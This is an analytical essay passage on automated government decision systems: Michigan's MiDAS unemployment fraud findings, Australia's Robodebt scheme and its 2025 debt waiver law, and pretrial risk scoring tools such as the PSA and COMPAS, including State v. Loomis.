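Suppose a claimant in her position earns $100 in the first week of each two-week pay period and $300 in the second, and her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. She is paid $400 for the two weeks and reports $200 for each. In the first week she overstates her earnings by $100 and gets $50 too little in benefits. In the second she understates them by $100 and gets $50 too much. After twenty weeks she has received the right total. But if the software counts only the weeks in which she got too much, it finds ten overpayments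 of $50. They add up to $500, just enough for the higher penalty, so she owes $2,500.

Her figures are also evidence against fraud, since someone trying to cheat would be unlikely to overstate her pay every other week. An official could have seen this pattern in a minute by looking at two payslips, but MiDAS compared each week separately and had no rule for recognising it.

Martin had received about $2,000 in benefits, and the state demanded almost $9,000. The dispute lasted a year and a half, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end. In April 2016 an administrative law judge dismissed the charges almost at once. She says she then had to call the agency every day to recover the $5,200 it had already collected.

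### What the error rates count

The error rates of 92 and 93 per cent that critics of MiDAS often cite are each based on a different subset of its cases.

The 92 per cent figure comes from the Auditor General, who found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so this figure could overstate the error rate among those who did not. The 93 per cent figure comes from the agency's own first review, which reversed 20,965 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. Together, these two numbers imply that the agency had reviewed about 22,500 findings. About 30,000 others had yet to be reviewed.

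The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a much lower interim figure, reporting that the agency had reversed 47.5 per cent of the cases it had reviewed so far that year, from a group of about 28,000. The most complete count came in August 2017, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covers 62,784 unappealed cases and excludes 4,955 that were resolved on appeal.

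| Review | Cases covered | Findings not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor General, February 2016 | Findings that claimants appealed | 92% |
| Agency, first review | About 22,500 findings | 93% |
| Agency, May 2017 | Findings reviewed so far that year, from about 28,000 | 47.5% |
| Agency, August 2017 | 40,195 unappealed findings made by computer alone | 85% |
| Agency, August 2017 | 22,589 unappealed findings that the computer started and then referred to an investigator | 44% |

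The last two rows together show about 44,100 reversals out of 62,784 findings, or 70 per cent. The reversal rate was roughly half as high where an investigator was involved as where none was, though investigators may have received different kinds of cases. The agency later judged that more than four in ten of the findings involving an investigator were wrong.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency also said that most of the reversed MiDAS fraud findings involved people who had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. In other cases, the employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and it turned out that the claimant had not earned them in the weeks she claimed benefits. CSG had advised the agency to average earnings across the weeks if neither side supplied credible figures. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

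### The lawsuits

Grant Bauserman collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested before the deadline, but the agency still intercepted his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 he filed a class action in the state courts, arguing that the agency had taken people's property without proper notice or a chance to be heard. Three weeks later the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had concealed nothing. It cancelled the findings and returned his money.

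The agency argued that the claimants had sued too late and that courts could not award damages for a breach of the state constitution. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed Bauserman and a second claimant, Teddy Broe, to continue. It excluded a third, Karl Williams, because he had not filed within six months of the state first taking his property. In July 2022 the court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages from the state for a breach of its constitution if no other adequate remedy exists. Justice Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create a right to damages. The state agreed to settle the case for $20 million later that year.

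An earlier federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, had changed the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's procedures. In the settlement, the agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, keep wage records that tie earnings to particular weeks, and postpone collection while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). The weekly records would have helped people whose employers reported only quarterly totals, but not Martin, whose employer had reported every week correctly.

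Cahoo's group had less success. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the questionnaires and notices constitutionally deficient. But in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors because the four remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. These lawsuits concerned whether people had a fair chance to answer the accusation, and no court had to decide how much a claimant's poverty should count once she had admitted a lie.

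### From MiDAS to MiUI

Michigan's legislature later banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by computer. It also cut the penalty for a first offence to the amount of the overpayment. In the twenty-week example, this would reduce the bill from $2,500 to $1,000, although the claimant should owe nothing.

MiDAS stayed in use for eleven years after the automatic fraud findings stopped. Responding to the audit *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained that MiDAS still stopped payments and sent a questionnaire when information on an ordinary claim conflicted. The agency opened 4,506 cases for investigation in 2018 and 30,938 in part of 2023. It attributed the increase partly to the pandemic and partly to more checks against other government databases.

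In April 2023, the agency had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement. The new system, MiUI, fully replaced the old one on 9 November 2026. Briscoe (2026), in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, reports that officials want to automate routine tasks so that staff can give more individual attention to complicated claims. A July 2026 change in the law had already altered how people appeal and apply for relief from repaying benefits, according to The Alpena News' *What you need to know about changes to unemployment law* (2026).

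Michigan Legal Help's *Getting Unemployment Benefits*, a guide for claimants, warns that the agency might still decide someone has committed fraud if the earnings she reports differ from her employer's figures. Claimants now certify their earnings every week instead of every two weeks, so a worker paid every two weeks has to report her first week's earnings before she receives her payslip.

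## Robodebt and Australia's debt waiver for coerced claimants

Michigan's software compared what a person had reported for each week with her employer's figures. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, between about July 2015 and November 2019, the government took people's incomes from tax records for a longer period, often a whole year, and assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. It then demanded money from those whose own reports did not match, so a person could receive a demand after reporting every dollar correctly. Claimants whom a violent partner had forced to give false figures could owe a correctly calculated debt, but until December 2025 the law prevented officials from waiving it.

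### How income averaging created debts

The amount of a person's benefit depended on her earnings in each fortnight, which she reported fortnightly. The Department of Human Services, now called Services Australia, checked those reports against tax office data. It spread a person's taxed income evenly over a set period and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported, as Justice Beach (2026) described in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. For many people the period was the full financial year, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

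Suppose Dan works in a warehouse from July to December and earns $2,000 a fortnight. He then loses the job and claims benefits from January to the end of the tax year in June. The benefit is $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100. He earns nothing in those 13 fortnights, reports zero income and correctly receives $7,150.

His tax record shows $26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and treats the result, $1,000, as his income in every fortnight, including those when he was out of work. That income would have entitled him to only $100 a fortnight, so the software calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights. This gives a debt of $5,850, although he owes nothing.

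Another claimant might have earned $1,000 every fortnight all year, claimed benefits from January and hidden her wages. She really would owe $5,850. Her tax record also shows $26,000, so no calculation based on that figure and the reports alone could distinguish her from Dan.

Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, and people who need benefits for part of a year rarely have them. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for a public inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that the assumption of steady earnings was especially unrealistic for students, because the academic year and the tax year cover different months. According to Justice Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

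### Why people in crisis could not answer

When the software found a discrepancy, the department asked the claimant to explain it. If he did not, he owed the money, and the department could take it from his later benefits, tax refund or bank account. Dan would have needed payslips or bank statements to show that all his earnings came before January. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* calls this a reversal of the burden of proof. Claimants had to find documents, often several years old, that the department had the power to demand itself.

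The reviews went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a letter sent in 2016 could concern wages from six years earlier. Shortly before Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

Anyone might struggle to find a payslip from 2011, but some people had much less chance of finding one. A man sleeping in his car might never have seen the letter. A woman who had fled a violent home might have left her papers behind, and her old employer might have closed. These people might have done nothing wrong, so their circumstances mattered as the reason they could not prove it rather than as an excuse. An official could have helped by giving them more time or asking the employer for the records. Instead, Michigan treated a missing answer as proof of fraud, and the Australian department treated averaged income as actual income when a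 person did not answer.

### The royal commission and the settlements

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, set up in August 2022, found that averaging neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to a summary by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, the evidence she heard was that welfare fraud was tiny, but ministers had for years given the opposite impression.

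Justice Beach's judgment quotes her report on how the plan reached Cabinet. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handles benefits policy, warned that the law required officials to consider a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March they had drafted a proposal stating that it needed none. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

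In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of the six people Holmes had referred to the commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to independent member of parliament Kate Chaney's statement *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Mark Withnell had misled officials preparing the 2015 cabinet submission. Serena Wilson had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017. Both officials had deceived people who could have questioned the scheme. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that the commission made no finding of corruption against Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

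The government refunded or cancelled the debts based on averaging. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of about $112 million. The royal commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. Justice Beach approved this second settlement on 23 June 2026.

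People can take a fixed payment of $1,750 without supplying evidence if they lost money to a debt based entirely on averaging, or if the department collected more than they owed. People who had repaid nothing, or who owed at least as much as the department had collected, can take $1,000 if they show that the demand caused them loss. Anyone who can prove greater harm may ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The fixed payments are partly meant for people who cannot document their losses, which is sensible because people had incurred debts when they could not document their wages.

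About 125,000 people have registered for compensation, according to the broadcaster SBS. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, states that fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027 and that payments for individual assessments start in mid-2028. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reports that the company that funded the litigation, which the judge awarded $35 million, has taken a dispute over its payout to the appeals court.

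The settlement pays nothing to people who answered the department's letter and whose debts the department calculated from the information they sent. About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 class action members were in this group, according to the Parliamentary Library's briefing for members of parliament, *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025*.

### Correct debts and the "knowingly" bar

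A refund for miscalculated debts does not help someone who was in fact overpaid. The Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee recounts a case study that the government used to explain its 2025 bill. Person L reported that their partner earned $500 a fortnight from part-time work, when the partner was earning $3,500. Person L did so only under coercion from the partner, who wanted to profit from the higher benefit. Services Australia discovered the false reports and raised a debt against Person L. A social worker recommended waiving the debt because of the coercion and domestic violence, but the official in charge had no power to do so.

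Section 1237AAD of the Social Security Act 1991 lets officials waive all or part of a debt in "special circumstances". But they could not use it if the debt resulted, even partly, from the debtor or another person "knowingly" making a false statement or breaking the benefit rules. Ruth, the invented claimant who typed a false figure while her partner threatened to beat her, would have been denied a waiver for the same reason as Person L.

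Tribunals had interpreted "knowingly" to mean with actual knowledge and by deliberate choice, so a careless or even reckless mistake did not count. This interpretation protected some vulnerable people. In a case from 2000, a mother had become depressed while caring for a child with a disability and had not reported a change in her circumstances. The tribunal found that her capacity to deal with her responsibilities was so impaired that she had not knowingly failed to report the change.

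Ruth could not use that argument, because she knew that the figure was false and knew what would happen if she corrected it. Under the waiver rule, the official could consider only whether someone had lied knowingly, not why they had done so.

The words "or another person" made the rule even harsher. If Ruth's partner had knowingly sent in the false figures without telling her, officials could not have waived her debt.

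Welfare-rights lawyers described such cases to a Senate inquiry in 2010, which recommended a review of the waiver rules. The Australian Law Reform Commission proposed changes in 2011, and a parliamentary inquiry into financial abuse called for an amendment in 2024. Parliament acted fifteen years after the Senate inquiry, a delay almost as long as the one before the Dutch hardship clause.

### What the 2025 Act changed

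The new rule is in the Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (Act No. 79). The Act received royal assent on 4 December 2025, and the waiver rule took effect the next day. It applies to debts raised before or after that date, so people previously refused a waiver can ask again. Parliament made the same change to the laws on family assistance, parental leave and student assistance.

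An official can now consider a waiver in any of four situations:

- Neither the debtor nor anyone else knowingly made a false statement or broke the rules.
- The debtor did so, but her conduct was "justified in the circumstances".
- Another person did so, and the debtor did not know.
- Another person did so and the debtor knew, but she was justified in not correcting it.

Ruth needs the second of these. If her partner had filled in the form himself, she could rely on the third, or on the fourth if she had found out and been too frightened to report him.

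The new test is looser than justification in criminal law. The Department of Social Services' *Waiver of debt on the basis of special circumstances*, a guide for officials, gives "justified" its ordinary meaning, which includes having a satisfactory reason or excuse. An official can therefore think Ruth's statement was wrong and still find that her conduct passes the test. The test takes account of how the situation looked to the debtor. The government's examples of relevant circumstances include duress, financial coercion, domestic violence, mental illness, homelessness, natural disaster and serious dependence on drugs or alcohol. Ruth could pass this test even if she failed the stricter English test for duress.

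If Ruth passes this test, the official must still decide that special circumstances make a waiver desirable, and that a waiver is more appropriate than a write-off, which stops collection but leaves the debt in place. Even then, the waiver is discretionary and may cover only part of the debt. According to the guide, people who had the use of the money and can repay it without excessive hardship should generally do so. This favours Ruth if her partner kept the money, but weakens her case if the couple spent it on rent.

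Financial hardship alone still does not count as special circumstances. Under the guide, a debtor's circumstances must distinguish them from the many others who have to repay, and lack of money does little to distinguish one benefit claimant from another. Hardship can count alongside something else, and it can help show that a false statement was justified. The parent who made a false claim to buy insulin could cite her poverty to help pass the conduct test, and her child's illness might then count as a special circumstance. If she could show only that she had no money, she could expect at most a write-off, and Services Australia could resume collection once she found work.

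### Who has to disclose the abuse, and who decides

Comparing income records cannot reveal that Ruth's partner was standing behind her. Services Australia may already know about the violence from an earlier call or a social worker, and the Department of Social Services tells officials to look for such information in a debtor's file. They should not ask her for it again. If the file contains nothing about the violence, she will usually have to raise it herself, however much privacy she loses by doing so.

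Officials should normally accept a debtor's account as truthful unless other evidence contradicts it. They may ask for more evidence if they have reason to doubt her or if the debt is particularly large. Bank statements, court orders, or confirmation from a doctor or support service can support her account. If she no longer has any documents, a formal written declaration made before a witness can be enough. Deliberately lying in the declaration carries a penalty of up to four years in prison.

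In one of the guide's examples, which is very close to Ruth's case, a person makes a false statement because she fears violence from her partner. She does not have to prove that she was afraid or that her fear was credible, and the official considers only whether her conduct was justified given that fear. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to seek more evidence when a debt is large, and officials could reasonably disagree about which passage applies to a debt of several thousand dollars.

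Someone who lied for her own benefit could take advantage of the waiver. The English judges in *Dao* had the same worry about duress. But a waiver costs the state some money, whereas a successful defence of duress prevents a conviction, so it is reasonable to accept weaker evidence for the waiver. If officials demanded documents from everyone, they would often reject the victims whose partners had been most careful to leave none.

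The new waiver rule does not expressly require a person to make the decision. The guide describes the waiver as discretionary and dependent on the facts of each case, which in practice calls for an official's judgment. The guide does not include the number of waivers granted or refused, so it does not show how officials apply the new test.

Since 20 March 2026 the Act has required officials to waive debts below $250, a threshold that now rises with inflation. For student assistance debts, it expressly allows a computer program to do this. Under the old rule for most benefits, the limit was $200, but officials could still collect debts of $50 or more from people receiving payments. A person on benefits might therefore have to repay $150 when a former claimant with a job did not. The new rule helps coerced claimants with small debts because they no longer have to tell anyone about the abuse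 to get relief, though Services Australia can still act on suspected fraud.

### Objections to the Act

Economic Justice Australia, a welfare-rights organisation, supported removing the old bar but wanted Parliament to remove all the conditions on special circumstances waivers. It feared that the new test, whether conduct was "justified in the circumstances", could become another hurdle for victims of domestic violence. That fear seems well founded. An official can already refuse an ordinary fraudster on the ground that a waiver would not be desirable, so the extra test protects little public money and makes a victim defend what she did. Its main advantage is that it separates blame from the other reasons for refusal, which may make a bad decision easier to challenge.

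Most of the Act concerns a different problem, income apportionment. Where a claimant's pay period overlapped two or more benefit fortnights, officials had spread her wages across the days in those fortnights, whether or not she had worked on them. This method used actual payslips, so it was much less crude than averaging a year's income from tax data, but it was also unlawful. In an example from the Parliamentary Library, the method makes a correct payment of $526.50 over four weeks appear to be $62.70 too high.

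Apportionment dates back to at least 1991 and may have affected debts of more than three million people. The Act makes past calculations valid and offers most of those affected between $200 and $600 for each debt. It expressly excludes Robodebt's averaging from this validation, but the Parliamentary Library found it unclear how the exclusion applies to people who answered a Robodebt letter with payslips and then received a debt based on apportionment.

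When Services Australia recalculated 410 debts from a sample, 264 went down, by an average of $194, and 119 went up. The government argued that the differences were usually small and that recalculating millions of debts would cost billions of dollars. The charity Anglicare Australia objected that retrospective validation denied people proper consideration of their cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was concerned that the bill did nothing for people prosecuted over such debts. The government has contacted 159 people whose prosecutions were affected, and in November 2023 two people convicted in such cases were serving custodial sentences.

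On 29 October 2025, after three parliamentary committees had reported on the bill, the government added a section on people wanted by the police, without announcing it beforehand. If a person is wanted on an outstanding arrest warrant for a serious violent or sexual offence, senior police can ask for her benefits to stop. The minister responsible for the federal police can then cancel them by notice, but must first consider the danger the person poses to the community and the likely effect on any dependants the minister knows about. The person can challenge the notice in court but cannot use the ordinary benefit appeals system.

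The government argued that fugitives suspected of such crimes should not receive public money. The Antipoverty Centre's *Civil society groups call on government to abandon police power* (2025) lists 18 organisations that opposed the amendment, many because it punishes people before conviction. One of them, the Council of Single Mothers and their Children, warned that violent partners are often skilled at using government systems against their victims, and that false reports already lead authorities to treat some single mothers as the perpetrators. A woman in that position could lose her income under the same Act that allows officials to waive her debt.

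In the United States, a similar rule from 1996 affected many elderly and vulnerable people who did not know about the warrants against them. After a class action settlement in 2009, the Social Security Administration agreed to stop suspending benefits solely because of a warrant, unless the charge was escape or flight. The Australian power is narrower because it covers only offences with a maximum sentence of at least seven years and requires a minister's decision. But the Act does not oblige the minister to find out whether the person knows about the warrant or why she has not gone to the police.

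## Risk scores in American courts

Under Australia's new waiver test, an official can ask why a claimant gave false figures. In the United States, many judges deciding whether to release someone before trial receive a risk score that doesn't include the reasons for the person's past conduct. Some states also give judges risk scores at sentencing. Predicting behavior doesn't require those reasons, but they matter once a judge treats a missed hearing as bad faith or a high score as grounds for a longer sentence.

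Prison Policy Initiative's *How many jail stays are due to missed court dates?*, a briefing from January 2026, estimates that missed hearings played a part in at least 13 per cent of the 7.9 million jail bookings in 2024. In 546,000 bookings, a missed hearing was the only reason.

### How the Public Safety Assessment counts a missed hearing

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. The tool uses nine facts about a person's age, charges and record to predict a failure to appear, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. A failure to appear is a recorded absence from a required court date, whatever the reason, but the PSA counts one only if the court responded, for example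 by issuing an arrest warrant.

Four of the nine facts affect the failure-to-appear score. The points come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which publishes the tool's rules.

| Fact on record | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of the arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Failure to appear in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
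| Failure to appear more than two years ago | 1 |

The total, from 0 to 7, converts to a score from 1 to 6. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 give scores of 1, 2 and 3. A total of 3 or 4 gives a score of 4, a total of 5 or 6 gives a 5, and a total of 7 gives a 6. Missed hearings account for up to five of the seven points.

Neil and Carla, two hypothetical defendants, each have one old conviction and are awaiting trial for shoplifting. Both miss a hearing, Neil because he has moved to another state to avoid the trial and Carla because her bus never came. The judge issues warrants for both, but withdraws Carla's when she goes to the courthouse the next morning. Three months later, while the shoplifting cases are still open, the police arrest both of them on new charges. Each gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. The total of 4 points converts to a score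 of 4. If the bus had come, Carla would have had 2 points and a score of 3.

The judge's decision to withdraw the warrant does not help Carla. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) still counts a withdrawn warrant unless the court withdrew it on the day it was issued. If Carla had reached the courthouse that same afternoon, she might have kept her score of 3. If she had been due in court for two separate cases at that hour, the manual would count two failures to appear because of the same bus, bringing her total to 6 and her score to 5.

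The manual also covers a defendant who tells an interviewer that she missed court because she was in hospital and physically unable to attend. Staff must still count the absence, because they may use only official records and nothing that she reports herself. They also count an absence when there is no proof that she received the summons, but leave it out if records confirm that she was in jail or prison at the time. The databases that staff search show time in jail or prison but not hospital stays, which can make attendance just as impossible.

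This strictness is sensible because the developers worked out how well recorded absences predict later ones. If one county forgave hospital stays and another did not, the same score would mean different things in the two places. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) even forbids staff to add up the points by hand, but it allows them to tell the judge about extenuating circumstances. So Carla's reason cannot change her score, but it can affect the judge's decision if someone mentions it.

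Multnomah County, Oregon, used to interview people in jail for an older scoring tool. According to *Evidence to Move Forward*, an evaluation for the county by Lovins and Magnuson (2026), the interviews took so much staff time that judges often had no score. In June 2023 the county switched to the PSA, which let it score every adult booked into the jail. The old formula used only three answers from the interview, so losing it may have done defendants little harm. But it also took away a chance for someone like Carla to mention the bus.

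### Flight and other absences

Lauryn Gouldin, a legal scholar, argued in 2018 that courts should stop treating different kinds of missed court appearance as the same risk. *Failure to Appear in Court* (Currin, 2026), a review of research for Dane County, Wisconsin, builds on her distinction. Gouldin defines true flight as leaving the jurisdiction. Most people who miss court stay in the area. Some of them persistently dodge the court, but many others forgot the date, had no transport or could not leave work. Gouldin separates these groups by their intentions, how often they stay away, how hard they are to find and what would bring them to court.

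Flight appears to be rare. In federal statistics for 2009, 17 per cent of felony defendants released before trial missed at least one hearing, but only 3 per cent were still missing a year later. Many unserved warrants concern minor charges. The Connecticut Sentencing Commission (2026) counted 37,947 active warrants for failure to appear in September 2025, of which 81 per cent were for misdemeanours.

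Because flight is rare, counting it together with other absences distorts Carla's predicted risk only slightly. About 35 per cent of the people in Multnomah County who scored 4 went on to miss a hearing. If 5 of every 100 people with that score once fled, and 4 of those 5 will miss court again, then about 31 of the other 95, or 33 per cent, must miss a hearing to produce the overall rate. Carla's risk is therefore close to the group's average, but the score badly underestimates Neil's.

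The greater danger to Carla comes from how a judge uses the score. Electronic monitoring might make sense for Neil, but a text message and a later hearing time would do more for Carla. A judge who sees only that both scored 4 has no reason to treat them differently.

### Why people miss court

The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Court Reminders Have Broad Bipartisan Support* (2025) reports a national poll of 2,016 adults. Of those who had been involved in a court case, or lived with someone who had, 19 per cent said they or the other person had missed a court date. Asked for the main reason, 37 per cent of this group cited forgetting, 8 per cent receiving no notice and 5 per cent confusing information. The poll covered civil, family and traffic cases as well as criminal ones, so these shares may not hold for people facing criminal charges.

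Currin describes a survey that comes closer. The Crime and Justice Institute questioned 432 people who had been arrested for missing court in Jefferson County, Kentucky, and Salt Lake County, Utah. Forgetting the date and not knowing about it were again the most common reasons. About half had trouble finding transport, and 68 per cent of those with dependants had trouble finding care for them. Few said they had stayed away on purpose, though people with more serious charges said so more often. The survey probably understates deliberate avoidance, because people under arrest have little reason to admit to it and those who had successfully fled could not be questioned.

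*Understanding Court Absence and Reframing “Failure to Appear”* (Safety and Justice Challenge, 2023) draws on interviews with 50 people in Lake County, Illinois. Investigators from the public defender's office conducted 46 of the interviews in jail. The sample is small and consists of people too poor to hire a lawyer, but the interviews give details that a survey cannot. One homeless man, whom the researchers call Jack, had to stay at a library until 2.30 each afternoon or risk losing his shelter bed that night. He emailed the pretrial office to explain and wrongly believed that this had moved his hearing. Of those interviewed, 28 per cent said that going to court on the day of their hearing would have put their income, food or shelter at risk.

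Jack knew about his obligations and stayed in the library anyway, so his absence was partly a choice, though a constrained one because the alternative was a night on the street. Someone who forgot the date did not choose to miss court. Others in Lake County were too frightened to come, and their position is less clear. Fear of jail doesn't normally excuse a defendant from answering a charge, but one woman said a judge had made her cry at the previous hearing and refused her request to arrive at three o'clock, when her parents could drive her. She had asked for a lawful way to attend, which counts in her favour.

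Currin summarises a San Francisco study of 3,699 cases in which housing predicted missed hearings better than any other factor the researchers examined. People living on the street or in a shelter were nearly 1.5 times as likely to miss a hearing as those with stable or transitional housing. All the defendants were under supervision meant for people with high needs or a high risk of absence or rearrest, so the result may not apply to everyone awaiting trial.

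People other than defendants also miss court, but their absences don't add points to anyone's risk score. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Showing Up for Court* discusses ten years of records from Philadelphia, where a police officer, lawyer, victim or witness failed to appear in 53 per cent of cases and the defendant in 19 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, since a case has several witnesses and officers but often only one defendant. Still, it suggests that finding a time everyone can attend is hard, even when attending is part of some people's jobs.

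### What reminders show about choice

Reminders such as text messages tend to improve court attendance, which suggests that some people who miss hearings did not decide to stay away. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Underuse Court Date Reminders* (2025) cites a review in which reminders improved attendance in 11 of 12 studies, with reductions in missed dates of 11 to 61 per cent. If 20 in every 100 people normally miss a hearing, between about 18 and 8 would miss it after a reminder. The effect tended to be larger for minor offences.

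New York City redesigned its summons for low-level offences to make the court date and place easier to find, and it sent text reminders. Dholakia (2024), in *Millions of People in the U.S. Miss Their Court Date*, reports that these measures reduced missed dates by 13 to 21 per cent and avoided nearly 30,000 warrants. When the researchers asked people why they thought defendants missed court, members of the public tended to assume that it was deliberate, while professionals did not.

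A reduction of 21 per cent means that if 200 of 1,000 people would have missed court without a reminder, 158 miss it with one. The other 42 attend because of a text message. Without it, each would have had a recorded absence, which a later judge might have taken as evidence of defiance. Some of the remaining 158 fled, but others did not choose to miss court, such as those who had no childcare or had changed their phone number.

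Some of the 42 may not have forgotten their hearings. According to Currin, the most effective message in New York told people what would happen if they did not come, and a person who had been inclined to skip the hearing might have changed her mind on reading it. The trials therefore show that many absences are easy to prevent, but not that they are innocent. Still, a person who comes to court because of a single text is hardly a fugitive, even if she had been thinking of staying away.

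The evidence for practical help is weaker. Currin suggests that the county could offer bus passes or petrol cards, but neither the Kentucky and Utah survey nor the San Francisco study tested this. A person who names transport as a problem might still miss court with a bus pass for another reason, such as having no babysitter. In Kentucky and Utah, 79 per cent of those surveyed gave at least two reasons for their absence.

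Reminders can also make the remaining absences look worse than they are. Colorado raised the number of messages it sent from 56,000 to 224,000 by enrolling defendants automatically instead of having them sign up. But people in unstable housing often have no reliable phone number, as the San Francisco researchers found, so some defendants who miss hearings will never have received a message. A judge in a court that texts everyone may reasonably think they ignored it, and see them as more defiant than they are.

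### Facts that lower blame and raise a score

At sentencing, the same fact can make a defendant seem less blameworthy and raise his risk score. A 19-year-old with no job and no fixed address steals a coat in January. A judge considering blame might treat his age as mitigating, because young people have less mature judgment. She might also give some weight to his lack of money and shelter, particularly if she accepts Hart's argument about fair opportunity. But young people are rearrested more often than older people, and in many datasets so are people without work or stable housing. A model that includes these facts will therefore tend to give the 19-year-old a higher risk score.

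The PSA adds 2 points, out of a possible 13, to the new-arrest score of anyone aged 22 or younger. It doesn't use work or housing as factors, but other pretrial tools do. *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* (Petis, 2023) lists factors used in versions of the CPAT, including whether a person has a phone, owns or rents their home, contributes to housing costs, and has received mental health treatment. The revised version includes current employment or education. Each of these factors might help predict whether someone will miss court, but most also measure how much money the person has.

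COMPAS, a commercial tool that Northpointe designed for corrections departments, combines information from a defendant's criminal file with an interview. Its report scores the risks of misconduct before trial, general reoffending and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. A separate section assesses needs in areas such as employment, housing and substance abuse. One defendant's report, described in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, listed 21 questions and answers about his history, including how many times he had been arrested as an adult or juvenile (12) and how many times he had faced a new charge or arrest while on probation (4).

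The answer to questions like these is a number, which omits the circumstances behind each arrest. Someone who sleeps outdoors is more likely to be arrested for trespassing or loitering, so homelessness can raise the count even if no question mentions it. If the police had arrested Ruth, the invented benefit claimant whose partner threatened her, that arrest would also add one to her count.

The Wisconsin court quotes a warning from the state's corrections department that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age and has done badly under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The department expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10 per cent of cases because of circumstances the tool does not capture, and it encourages them to override the score. Michigan's consultants proposed a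 similar human review for fraud findings, but here the software's makers and users plan for disagreement from the start.

Unemployment and poor housing can also lead to help, since the needs part of the COMPAS report is meant to identify people who would benefit from job training or treatment. Whether these facts help or hurt the 19-year-old depends on which part of the report the judge relies on and for what purpose.

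### The limits in *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS gave him high scores on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history under supervision and the risk assessment, which in the judge's view suggested that he was extremely likely to reoffend.

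Loomis appealed on three grounds: he could not check how Northpointe had calculated the scores, because it treated its method as a trade secret; the scores described groups and not him individually; and they took account of his sex. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that although Loomis couldn't inspect the weights, he could check the answers on which the scores were based and argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. It accepted that including sex made the predictions more accurate.

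The court nevertheless restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider the scores when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but the score must not be the deciding factor, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report that contains the scores must also carry warnings that the method is secret, that no study had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some research suggests it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk.

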